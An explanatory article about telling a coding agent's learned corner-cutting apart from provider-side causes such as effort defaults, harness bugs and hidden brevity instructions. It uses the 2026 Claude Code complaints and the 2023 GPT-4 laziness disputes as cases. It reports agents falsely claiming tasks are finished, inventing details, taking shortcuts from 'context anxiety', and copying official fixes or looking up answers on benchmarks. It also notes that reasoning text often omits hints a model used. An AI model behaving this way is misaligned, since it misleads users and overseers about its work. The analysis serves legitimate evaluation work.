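# Provider-Side Causes Mistaken for Corner-Cutting by Language Models

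## What stands between a model's weights and its answer

A coding agent is a language model with tools for opening, changing and running files on a programmer's computer. A common complaint is that these agents edit files they never read and then report the job done. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, made such a complaint about Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude Code claimed to have finished tasks it had not, and the log analysis she attached described it as often editing code before fully reading it.

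The natural conclusion is that the model has learned to skip steps, and perhaps it has. But quite different events could leave the same transcript behind:

- Training gave the model a habit of editing first, and it would do the same wherever it ran.
- The product sent the request at a lower effort setting, at which the model opens fewer files.
- An instruction that the user never saw told the model to be brief.
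- The agent read the file an hour earlier, and the program that keeps the conversation has since dropped that stretch of it.
- A smaller model answered under the same name.
- A fault on the server distorted the choice of words just where the model would have asked for the file.

Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what happens between the user's Enter key and the reply.

### From weights to words

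A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own integer in a fixed vocabulary. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training. Hallie (2026), a member of Anthropic's product team, explains how they are used in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The server multiplies the incoming tokens through the weights to get a next-token probability for every token in the vocabulary. After the code fragment "const x = await", the word "fetch" gets a high probability and "banana" almost none. The server picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

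A request does not change a model's weights, but the provider can still change the input to the calculation, how the machines carry it out, or what happens to the result.

### One request, layer by layer

The outermost layer is the product, including its harness, the program that supplies the model with instructions, tools and history. Claude Code's harness packs the user's message, the tool definitions, the conversation so far, any files in play and the project's standing instructions into a single request, and the model works from that alone. The model cannot open a file itself. It can only produce tokens that name a tool and its arguments, and the harness parses them, runs the tool and puts the result into the next request. "The agent has read the file" therefore means that the file's text is among the tokens now in front of the model. If the harness drops that text, the model can no longer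 use it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug in the spring of 2026 kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in much this way. The product's maker controls this layer, and users seldom see the request itself.

The request and reply together must fit into the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit for Claude models is 200,000 or 1 million tokens, and accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. A long session can therefore produce careless work even when every setting is correct.

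The model receives the system prompt, which contains the product maker's instructions, before the user's words. Research Computing at the University of Virginia defines it as a hidden prompt that sets the model's rules for the entire conversation. Developers whose programs send requests directly to the model through its API write the system prompt themselves, so they know what it contains. People using a finished product usually don't. For four days in April 2026, Claude Code's system prompt contained a new limit on message length.

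The request also carries a value for reasoning effort, on models that support one. Besides thinking time, the setting affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it pushes through a task before checking in, according to Hallie. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" in *Effort*, a page for developers. API developers can set the value. In a product, the maker picks the default, which the user may be able to change, as in Claude Code.

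Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who switches from one to the other by changing only the model's name lowers the effort by a level. Intermediaries can also interfere with the effort setting. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, ignored its customers' reasoning-effort field for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate "verbosity" field did set the effort.

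The next step is routing, the provider's choice of which server or model answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a server has handled a request, follow-ups are likely to go to the same server. One user can therefore have a bad session on a faulty server while a colleague notices nothing. The model name in the API response is the provider's own label and contains no information about the machine that answered.

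The serving stack is the hardware and software that run a model's weights to compute an answer. The provider chooses the numerical precision and how to divide the work among chips, and either choice can introduce errors. Users can see almost none of this except the speed. Anthropic states that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and it attributes the degraded answers of August and September 2025 to bugs alone. Ordinary users have no direct way to check these claims.

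### Drawing the next token

The weights yield a score for each possible token, and the sampling software turns the scores into a choice. With *z*ᵢ for the score of token *i* and *T* for the temperature, the probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Temperature controls the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and a lower temperature widens it. Top-p sampling then keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes for their combined probability to reach a threshold. Anthropic's postmortem gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical thresholds.

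Sampling settings can substantially change how an agent behaves, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose that, at temperature 1, an agent about to change a file has a 95% probability of asking to read it first and a 5% probability of editing it straight away, and treat each option as a single token. Over twenty such choices, the chance of at least one unread edit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of an unread edit falls to roughly 0.3% per choice, and the chance of at least one in twenty falls to about 5%. A top-p threshold of 0.95 would remove the option to edit straight away.

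API developers can set these values on some models, but not on Claude Opus 4.7, where OpenRouter warns that the request will succeed but the values will have no effect. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer. Third Bit's glossary describes output at that setting as deterministic, which is true of the formula, but Anthropic cautions that identical inputs may still produce different outputs across calls. A single transcript, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence.

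### Where the reply stops, and what the user sees of it

The output-token cap is the maximum number of tokens a response may contain. The developer or the product's maker sets it. When generation reaches the cap, the text breaks off and the API response records why in its stop-reason field. The developer can read this field, but a user of the finished product may see only a fragment. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, reasoning counts toward the cap even when the API does not return it, so long reasoning can leave too few tokens for the answer. The cap alone is unlikely to explain a final message that is a tidy report of success.

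Display is the last layer. Users never see Claude's raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and on current models the API omits even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Replying to a user's log analysis on Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (posting as bcherny) wrote that one of the changes at issue had only hidden the reasoning from the interface. He said the model still produced the reasoning, but anyone studying locally stored transcripts would find it missing. He also acknowledged two other changes that would have affected how much the model reasoned, so the logs reflected both a real reduction in reasoning and an apparent one.

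### Three definitions and a test

From here on, corner-cutting means doing less than the task requires while presenting the result as adequate. The term describes behaviour and implies no cause. An agent that does not run the tests and says so has not cut corners in this sense, even though it has done less than the task requires.

A provider-side cause is a setting or fault outside the weights that changes the model's output and comes from whoever serves the model or builds the product. Learned shortcutting is corner-cutting that comes from the trained weights and persists when the provider-side causes are removed.

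An investigator can test whether a layer contributes to corner-cutting by holding the weights fixed and changing only that layer, for example by giving the same model the same task at another effort level or with one line of the system prompt removed (an ablation). If the corner-cutting rate changes, that layer contributes to it. To test the effect of the weights, the investigator can run a different model in the same harness with the same prompt and settings. Both tests require changing one thing at a time and repeating each run often enough to distinguish a real effect from random variation in sampling.

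Holding the weights fixed is the hard part in practice. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware can do it, but a customer of a closed API has to rely on the model's name and the provider's assurance that the weights haven't changed.

### When training and setting act together

The test works cleanly when a layer acts on the model from outside, as a cap does when it cuts off a reply. It is harder to apply to effort settings. Hallie writes that the model "was trained to understand how to behave at each effort level", and that this learned behaviour is part of the weights. When such a model reads fewer files at low effort, both the setting and the training that gave the setting its meaning are causes. Similarly, an instruction to be brief has an effect only because the model was trained to follow instructions.

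An effort setting can be a written instruction to the model. Ronacher, a programmer who writes about these systems, reports that DwarfStar, which runs DeepSeek's models, requests maximum reasoning by adding a passage to the system prompt that begins "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted".

Corner-cutting can't always be attributed to either the provider or the model alone, because the effect of a provider's setting can depend on which weights receive it. Statisticians call this an interaction. In an invented example, model A cuts corners in 3% of tasks at high effort and 20% at low effort, while model B goes from 3% to 5%. Lowering the effort raises the rate by 17 percentage points with A and 2 with B, and the 15-point difference between those effects comes from the combination of setting and weights. Anthropic's documentation describes differences of this sort. According to it, Opus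 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, and Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts.

A low effort setting explains only part of the opening complaint. According to Hallie, a model at low effort tends to ask the user for more context rather than spend tokens working something out. That explains why the model didn't read the file, but not why it said the job was done. The cause of that claim could be in the weights or in some other layer.

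### Learned does not mean deliberate

A habit is learned if training made it more likely. Calling it deliberate also implies that the model somehow represented the full task, recognised that the shortcut fell short and took it anyway. Hallie's account of invented function names shows that a false statement can involve much less. The weights produce a sequence that looks plausible given the training patterns, without any lookup taking place. "All tests pass" could be produced in the same way, as the usual ending of a coding session.

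Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, a running count of the tokens left in its context window and writes that it trained the model to persist in a task until the end. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it apparently estimated that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. This behavior, which Cognition named "context anxiety", can be explained without assuming that the model decided to shirk. It looks learned, since Cognition had not seen it in earlier generations of models, and it conflicts with the purpose Anthropic describes.

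A model's reasoning text may not show such a decision, because it is an incomplete record. In an Anthropic experiment that a commenter quoted beneath bcherny's post, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints in its answers, it mentioned them in its reasoning only 25% of the time.

Providers' motives also need to be separated from causes. Fortune (2026) linked that spring's complaints about Claude to a lower default effort and said the purpose was to save tokens, whereas Anthropic listed long delays as its first reason. Lower effort affects the user's code in the same way under either motive.

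### What a wrong attribution costs

Mistaking a provider-side problem for corner-cutting leads users to the wrong remedy. Hallie advises checking the context first. She recommends a larger model if the model had everything it needed and clearly tried but still failed, and more effort if it skipped a file or didn't run the tests. This is sensible as long as the other layers are working. But if replies break off at the output cap and a user raises the effort because the model seems lazy, the extra reasoning counts toward the same cap and can make the breaks worse. An unnoticed change in settings can also waste time. A programmer in the Hacker News thread reported losing perhaps a day's work before noticing that Claude Code's default effort had dropped to medium.

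Researchers can attribute to a model a trait it lacks. FutureSearch, a company that runs language models on research tasks, found in its evaluations that Opus 4.6 effectively ignored the system prompt at low effort, and that medium effort fixed the problem. If FutureSearch had published the low-effort result without the effort setting, readers would have taken it to mean that Opus 4.6 does not follow instructions.

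Provider-side settings can also hide a trait that a model has. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition stopped Sonnet 4.5 from taking shortcuts by enabling a window of 1 million tokens but capping actual use at 200,000, so that the model always seemed to have room to spare. The weights had not changed, so an evaluator who tested only that setup would miss the habit, and a developer who later ran the model with an ordinary window could still encounter it.

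## Measuring whether the model really does less

An investigator needs to confirm that the model really does less before looking for a cause. A user can sincerely report that a model has become lazy when in fact the tasks have become harder, the project has grown or the novelty has worn off. To check, the investigator can measure how often the reported behavior occurs and compare that rate between two periods in which little else changed.

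### From complaint to counts

Harnesses for coding agents usually log every message and tool call, and most complaints about laziness correspond to something countable in those logs.

| Complaint | What to count | What can inflate the count |
|---|---|---|
| It edits blind | Reads per edit; share of edits to files the agent had not recently opened | A helper agent or a shell command did the reading |
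| It rewrites whole files | Whole-file writes as a share of all changes | The task calls for many new files |
| It stops early | Turns that end with the task unfinished, as a share of all turns | The agent met a real obstacle and reported it |
| It hands in stubs | Placeholder bodies as a share of the functions requested | The user asked for a skeleton |
| It claims to be done | Completion claims that the log contradicts, as a share of all such claims | The check ran outside the logged session |

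The last count comes closest to measuring corner-cutting, which requires that the model present inadequate work as adequate. A script can catch some cases by searching final messages for phrases such as "all tests pass", then checking whether a test run followed the last edit and whether it passed. The script will miss a stub described as a finished function, which takes a hidden test or a human reader to find. The other counts measure doing less, which is sometimes right, as when the model fixes a typo without reading six files.

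For a fair comparison, the agent should do the same tasks in both periods, starting from the same copy of the code, with a definition of "done" written beforehand. The investigator should also choose the baseline dates without looking at the counts, because if the baseline is the best fortnight on record, later fortnights will look worse even if nothing changed. Each log entry needs the model's name, the harness version, the effort setting and the stop reason, and someone has to archive the raw files before the software deletes them.

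### Issue 42796

Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code is the best-known attempt at such counts. She filed it on GitHub on 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), and PC Gamer reports that a LinkedIn post tied the account, StellarAccident, to her. The engineer Ben Vanik supplied the data and has published the analysis under his account name. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the counts, the method and one of the scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from Vanik's logs, which cover 30 January to 1 April and four projects, most of them parts of the IREE compiler.

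The totals in the press match Vanik's: 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. His main behavioural results were these.

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Whole-file writes also rose, from 4.9% of changes in the first period to 10.0% in the last.

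Press coverage changed the meaning of some of these numbers. The 6.6 and 2.0 are total read calls divided by total edit calls, so they don't measure how many different files the model opened before a given edit. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a practitioner's long account of the affair, cites a 642% increase in the model's use of the word "simplest", but that figure comes from benvanik's count of words in the user's prompts. The model's own use rose from 2.7 to 4.7 per 1,000 tool calls, or about 74%.

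The reported 80-fold rise in API requests between February and March, which Agent Hypervisor also repeats, doesn't fit the rest of the data. The edit counts imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February, but the usage table lists only 1,498 requests for all of February. That would mean more than ten tool calls per request, compared with one or two in March. February's request log is probably incomplete, as Vanik acknowledges January's is. The estimated rise in monthly cost from $345 to $42,121 is based on the same log.

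The early-stop count needs the most care. A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point in a session, and Anthropic lists Stop among the events that occur once per turn. Vanik's Stop hook searched the model's final message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "known limitation". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent the model an instruction to continue. Vanik reports 173 violations in the 17 days after 8 March, which press accounts give as "10 a day", and none before. However, his daily figures add up to 176 and his categories to 149. Claw Times, citing The Register, says the average covers the period to the end of March, but the daily log stops on the 25th.

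The zero is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which the model had used it, so the list was bound to match the bad period. A fair comparison would run the finished list over the final messages of both periods, and he doesn't describe doing so. The search also doesn't distinguish excuses from honest reports. For example, "I fixed the existing bug" matches one of the patterns. A model that names a known limitation is disclosing it, which is the opposite of corner-cutting as defined here. One commenter under bcherny's Hacker News reply wrote that Claude had found faults in his projects that predated its changes.

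AI Suka (2026) lists the four symptoms in the original complaint, the last of which is that Claude claims completion against instructions. Vanik's tables give fairly good evidence that the agent read less per edit, but they contain no count of these claims and almost no evidence of how often it lied about the result.

### Cherny's reply and the author's rejoinder

Vanik blamed a cut in reasoning. Each block of reasoning in the logs carries a string called a signature. In the 7,146 blocks where he had both the signature and the reasoning text, their lengths correlated at 0.971. From the signatures he estimated a median reasoning length of about 2,200 characters in the baseline, 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March, by which time Claude Code no longer stored the text. Because the visible text is a summary by another model, the relative fall is more informative than the character counts.

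Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, said hiding the text was a display change and attributed the fall in depth to two other changes. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. On 3 March, the default effort went from high to medium. Cherny advised users who wanted more reasoning to set effort to high and closed the issue.

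The report's author, posting as noxa, replied in the same thread as bcherny that this had not helped. He had maximum effort on, adaptive thinking off and a high limit on reasoning tokens, and still saw about a tenth of the former reasoning depth. He believed that Anthropic was varying reasoning with server load on its subscription plans and had hidden the reasoning text so that nobody would notice. His own tables show depth falling to about a quarter of its former level, not a tenth, and don't record which settings were active in which sessions.

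Cherny then read five transcripts from another user and changed part of his diagnosis. He wrote that these sessions had set effort to high on every request, so the default effort level was not the cause. He also wrote that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented a version number, a commit identifier and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results the same day, although another user in the thread said that turning it off made a huge difference.

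### What held up

Three weeks later, Anthropic confirmed that it had changed the default effort and called this the wrong tradeoff. It also found two later faults: a bug that discarded earlier reasoning and an instruction to be brief. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these products, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the harness was at fault, not the models.

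That verdict is too simple for the GitHub data, because reads per edit dropped in mid-February, before any of the causes on Anthropic's list. They fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and most of the decline was over before the default effort changed in early March. The reasoning bug dates from 26 March and the brevity instruction from 16 April, after the logs end.

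The model did change around then. The baseline period straddles the launch of Opus 4.6, and Vanik's tables don't separate sessions by model, so the comparison may be partly between two sets of weights. Adaptive thinking arrived at the same time as Opus 4.6. Agent Hypervisor points out that Anthropic's list leaves out adaptive thinking, which may mean that further checks did not support Cherny's suspicion or that the two agreed-on harness faults accounted for the same symptoms. Either way, the mid-February drop has no confirmed cause, and a change in the weights may still explain it.

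The evidence weighs against the claim about hiding the text. Vanik's estimate of reasoning depth was already about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all the text was visible, and about 600 once all of it was hidden.

The claim about server load is also weakly supported. benvanik reports that median signature length varied by a factor of 2.6 across the hours of the day before the text disappeared and by 8.8 afterwards, and takes this as a sign of rationing. But the two highest medians afterwards come from hours with few blocks of reasoning, 13 at 1 a.m. and 50 at 6 a.m. Without those two hours, the factor is again 2.6. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied its changes had anything to do with a shortage of computing power. An outsider could test the load theory by sending identical tasks through a subscription and through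 the API at the same hours. A commenter asked noxa for such a comparison, but the thread contains none.

A few users also reported a decline outside Claude Code. One user in the thread with bcherny had run Claude models since December in a different harness, which had barely changed, and found them unusable in the past month. If he was right, Claude Code's harness can't fully explain the decline. Anthropic says the API was unaffected. One person's impression from a thread full of angry people isn't enough to settle this, but anyone who kept logs from a second harness could check it.

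### Changed work and lost records

Claw Times quotes Laurenzo describing "a very consistent, high complexity work environment", but the appendix on costs in benvanik's copy shows otherwise. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. He typed about the same number of prompts in both months, so each session got less of his attention.

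A change in workload can by itself change the ratio of reads to edits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful compiler work takes 8 reads per edit and bulk work on new projects takes 1.5. If careful work falls from 78% of edits to 8%, the overall ratio drops from 6.6 to 2.0, even though the model behaves the same in both kinds of work. A shift that extreme seems unlikely, so the new projects probably explain only part of the fall. New projects also need new files, which would raise the share of whole-file writes. Calculating the ratio separately for a project that was active in both months would make it much clearer how much of the fall comes from the workload, but Vanik's tables don't include that calculation.

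Helper agents complicate the count further. They made 26% of the March requests, often to do research for a parent agent. If the helper reads a file and the parent edits it, a script that checks each log separately will record an edit without a read. InfoQ (2026) reports users' complaints that Claude Code delegates tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, so the logs may also mix models.

The baseline is also small, because Claude deleted Vanik's January logs, which held most of his earlier work. About 1,160 edits survive from the good period, against 14,900 from the bad one. Chance can't explain a rise from 6.2% to 33.7% on those numbers, but the baseline covers only two weeks of one person's work, and those weeks may have been unusual. The first, partial week had 21.8 reads per edit and the next had 6.3, so the ratio was already varying widely before the supposed decline. Most users can't check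 even this much. According to noxa, in the thread with bcherny, Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days unless the user changes the setting.

Without logs, people rely on memory, and they remember a new model's successes in its first week better than its failures. A sceptic in that thread wrote that people had been making the same complaint since GPT-4 without ever producing evidence, although they still had all their old conversations. Another user replied that he had given Claude Code nearly the same task twice, two weeks apart, and got a drastically worse result the second time. Repeating a task gives better evidence than memory does, but a single run at each date shows very little.

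Publicity also biases the number of complaints. The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, by VibeCodeHQ's count, and Axios described users trading anecdotes and benchmarks on three platforms. People who have just read that Claude has become lazy are more likely to notice the next skipped file, and users with no complaint rarely post. The volume of complaints is therefore a reason to start measuring, but a poor estimate of how many people have the problem. Dismissing the complaints is also risky. Anthropic began investigating in early March, could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and did not reproduce the problems in its own evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response.

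### Two disputes from 2023

Counts can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

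Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at the test questions in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). All the numbers in the primality test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. Neither version could tell the two apart, and only the default guess had changed. In the programming test, the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and Chen and his colleagues had run the replies without removing them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. Chen and his colleagues had found a real change in behaviour, which can break a customer's software, but no loss of capability.

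In late 2023 users complained that GPT-4 was returning outlines and placeholder comments where it used to write full code. OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any laziness was unintentional. Someone then proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this through the API by changing only the date in the system prompt. Over 477 replies for each month, the December replies were about 5% shorter, a statistically significant difference. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, could not reproduce the result. Even if it had held, a 5% reduction in length is much smaller than the change users described, and Lynch did not measure how often replies left out code.

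In January 2024, OpenAI released a new GPT-4 preview that it said was meant to reduce "laziness". Trying to fix the problem with a new model suggests that the cause was in the weights. OpenAI published no rate of unfinished tasks for either the old model or the new one, so nobody outside the company could tell how common the behaviour had been or whether it went away.

### How many runs it takes

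Suppose an investigator has a fixed set of tasks and wants to compare the success rate before a change, *p*₁, with the rate after it, *p*₂. By convention the test should raise a false alarm in no more than 5% of cases where nothing changed, and detect a real change of the given size in 80% of cases. With independent runs, the number needed on each side is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

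where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The difference appears squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the work. All the pass rates below are assumed, for illustration.

| What happens | Overall success rate | Runs per side |
|---|---|---|
| Every request gets slightly worse | 70% → 67% | about 3,760 |
| A fault cuts success from 70% to 40% on all requests | 70% → 40% | about 40 |
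| The same fault touches 16% of requests | 70% → 65.2% | about 1,500 |
| The same fault touches 0.8% of requests | 70% → 69.76% | about 570,000 |

The 3-point fall is about as large as the loss Anthropic later measured from its instruction to be brief. The 16% and 0.8% shares are the ones Anthropic gave for the worst hour and the start of a routing fault in August 2025. A fault that spoils nearly half of the otherwise successful requests it affects is practically invisible in an average over all requests when it affects so few of them. But it is obvious within a day to a user whose requests keep going to the bad server. So it helps to split the data by user, server or session before averaging, if the logs make that possible.

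Pairing reduces the numbers in the first row. The investigator runs the same tasks before and after the change, and looks only at those whose result differs. Tasks that always succeed or always fail then add no noise. Imagine a set in which 60% of tasks always pass, 20% never do and 20% pass half the time. The overall rate is 70%. If the change lowers the last group's rate from 50% to 35%, the overall rate falls to 67%, and about 10% of tasks will give different results in the two runs. The sample size becomes approximately

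*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *d* is the share of tasks whose results differ. With *d* at 10%, about 870 tasks are enough, each run once before and once after. If every task had the same 70% chance of success, *d* would be about 43% and pairing would save nothing. Running the set twice with no change at all gives an estimate of *d* before spending the rest of the budget.

Pairing works only if someone ran the same tasks in the earlier period. Ordinary customers can't bring back last month's harness and servers, so a few people now run a fixed set of tasks every day.

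### Public trackers

Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of the model companies, tests Claude Code each day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems that automated tests grade. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* also describes weekly and monthly totals, which at that pace would cover about 350 and 1,400 runs. At an assumed pass rate of 70%, the smallest drop these tests can reliably detect is about 27 percentage points between two days, 10 between two weeks, and 5 between two four-week months. These figures treat the runs as independent, so reusing the same tasks would make somewhat smaller drops detectable.

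A person who appears to be the tracker's maker admitted on Hacker News that the daily intervals were "not super useful" and said 50 runs cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At $2 to $3 a run, an unpaired test to detect a 3-point drop would cost $15,000 to $23,000.

In another Hacker News discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed there a harness fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January 2026. A tracker that does 50 runs a day collects 100 to 150 runs in that time. With 100 runs, the fault would have to lower the score by about 13 points to show up reliably, even if the baseline were known exactly.

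Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results for two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as a stock-market chart with 90% confidence intervals. If nothing changed over the 95 days, nine or ten of each agent's intervals would still miss the true rate by chance, and each miss could start another online thread claiming the model had gotten worse. In March, Benenson's *Introducing* (2026) presented Code Canary, which instead collects users' ratings after each session. This method covers real work and costs little, but the raters have read the same complaints as everyone else and bring different tasks every week.

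A tracker can measure a drop in performance accurately without showing what caused it. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab always runs the latest Claude Code release with the best current model, so the harness and the weights can both change between one data point and the next.

A steady pass rate doesn't prove that a model is working as carefully as before, either. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of software projects whether they would accept solutions to SWE-bench tasks, and their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. So an agent could read less, check less and write worse code while still passing the tests. If the trackers also published reads per edit and unsupported completion claims from their daily runs, readers would be able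 to see such a decline. Because the tasks are fixed, a change in the user's work couldn't explain it.

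## Reasoning effort, lost reasoning and instructions to be brief

Daily trackers can show that an agent has got worse, but not why. The first causes to check are the effort setting, the loss of the model's earlier reasoning, and the product's instructions about length. These are the closest to the user, and they are common and often easy to reverse. All three affected Claude Code in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic described them in a postmortem on 23 April.

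| Change | In force | Models | Who met it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anyone who had not chosen a level | Higher default restored |
| Bug that cleared earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | Version 2.1.101 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of the product in those four days | Limits removed in version 2.1.116 |

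The changes also affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, its kit for building agents.

### A lower default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens of reasoning delay the first visible word by five minutes. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse than high but was much faster on most tasks. It also made users' allowances last longer. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a dialog inside the product.

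Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests extra thought, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason. It describes reasoning effort as what economists call a credence good, something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it. A programmer who gets a bad edit at medium effort never sees the edit that high effort would have produced. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. By the time of the postmortem, the default was high for every model except Opus 4.7, which defaulted to "xhigh", a level above high.

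Checking for this cause takes a minute and involves setting the effort level explicitly and running the task again. However, the level selected in the menu may not be the one sent in the request. Before comparing five effort levels of Claude Opus 5, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) confirmed in the network traffic that each level produced a different request. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) left Claude Code's effort level to each machine's own settings. Its logs later showed that 13% of one group of "xhigh" sessions had run at high, and its remote machines recorded no level. According to the Claude Code changelog from Anthropic (2026), since 3 November a helper agent running a different model from the main conversation has used its own model's effort level instead of the session's.

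### What the setting changes

Sun and colleagues measured how reasoning effort changes an agent's work, using eight models on four benchmarks and keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. They had another model label each step in a sample of runs. On a version of SWE-Bench Pro from which they had removed leaked solutions, all eight models checked their work more at the highest effort level than at the lowest, both on tasks they passed at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On the original version, for tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. Someone comparing those transcripts might call the model lazy at low effort, although it solved the same tasks with about half as many calls.

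The effect on results is less consistent. When effort was raised from high to xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, but failed eight that it had solved before. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, so chance may explain some of those losses. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the postmortem, on ten legal tasks and found that medium effort beat high. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's reversal helped everyone. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model Kimi-K3 had a success rate of 69.7% at low effort and 78.4% at high, with no measurable gain beyond that.

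Raising the reasoning effort can make a model more likely to copy an existing answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained the project's history, which could include the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An investigator who raises the effort to rule out corner-cutting should specify which kind, because the model may skip fewer checks but copy more answers.

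FutureSearch points out that a limit on reasoning tokens is a different control from effort, since it caps thinking but doesn't prompt the model to think more. The robotics study gave Claude Opus 5 limits of 32,000 and 4,000 reasoning tokens per request and got indistinguishable sessions, because the model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the larger limit and 387 under the smaller. In the Hacker News thread with Cherny, noxa reported no benefit from a high limit on reasoning tokens, possibly because the model never came near it.

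### When the model decides whether to think

With adaptive thinking, a Claude model may skip reasoning on a given turn, even at high effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude "almost always" thinks at high effort and may skip thinking on simple queries at medium effort. One guide from AWS, a cloud company that sells access to Claude, says Claude always thinks at high effort, but AWS's *Adaptive thinking* keeps the "almost".

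In early April, bcherny read five transcripts in which the model had done no reasoning on the turns with invented details, such as a version number, even though effort was set to high. A developer who believed that the model "always thinks" at that setting would have ruled out missing reasoning.

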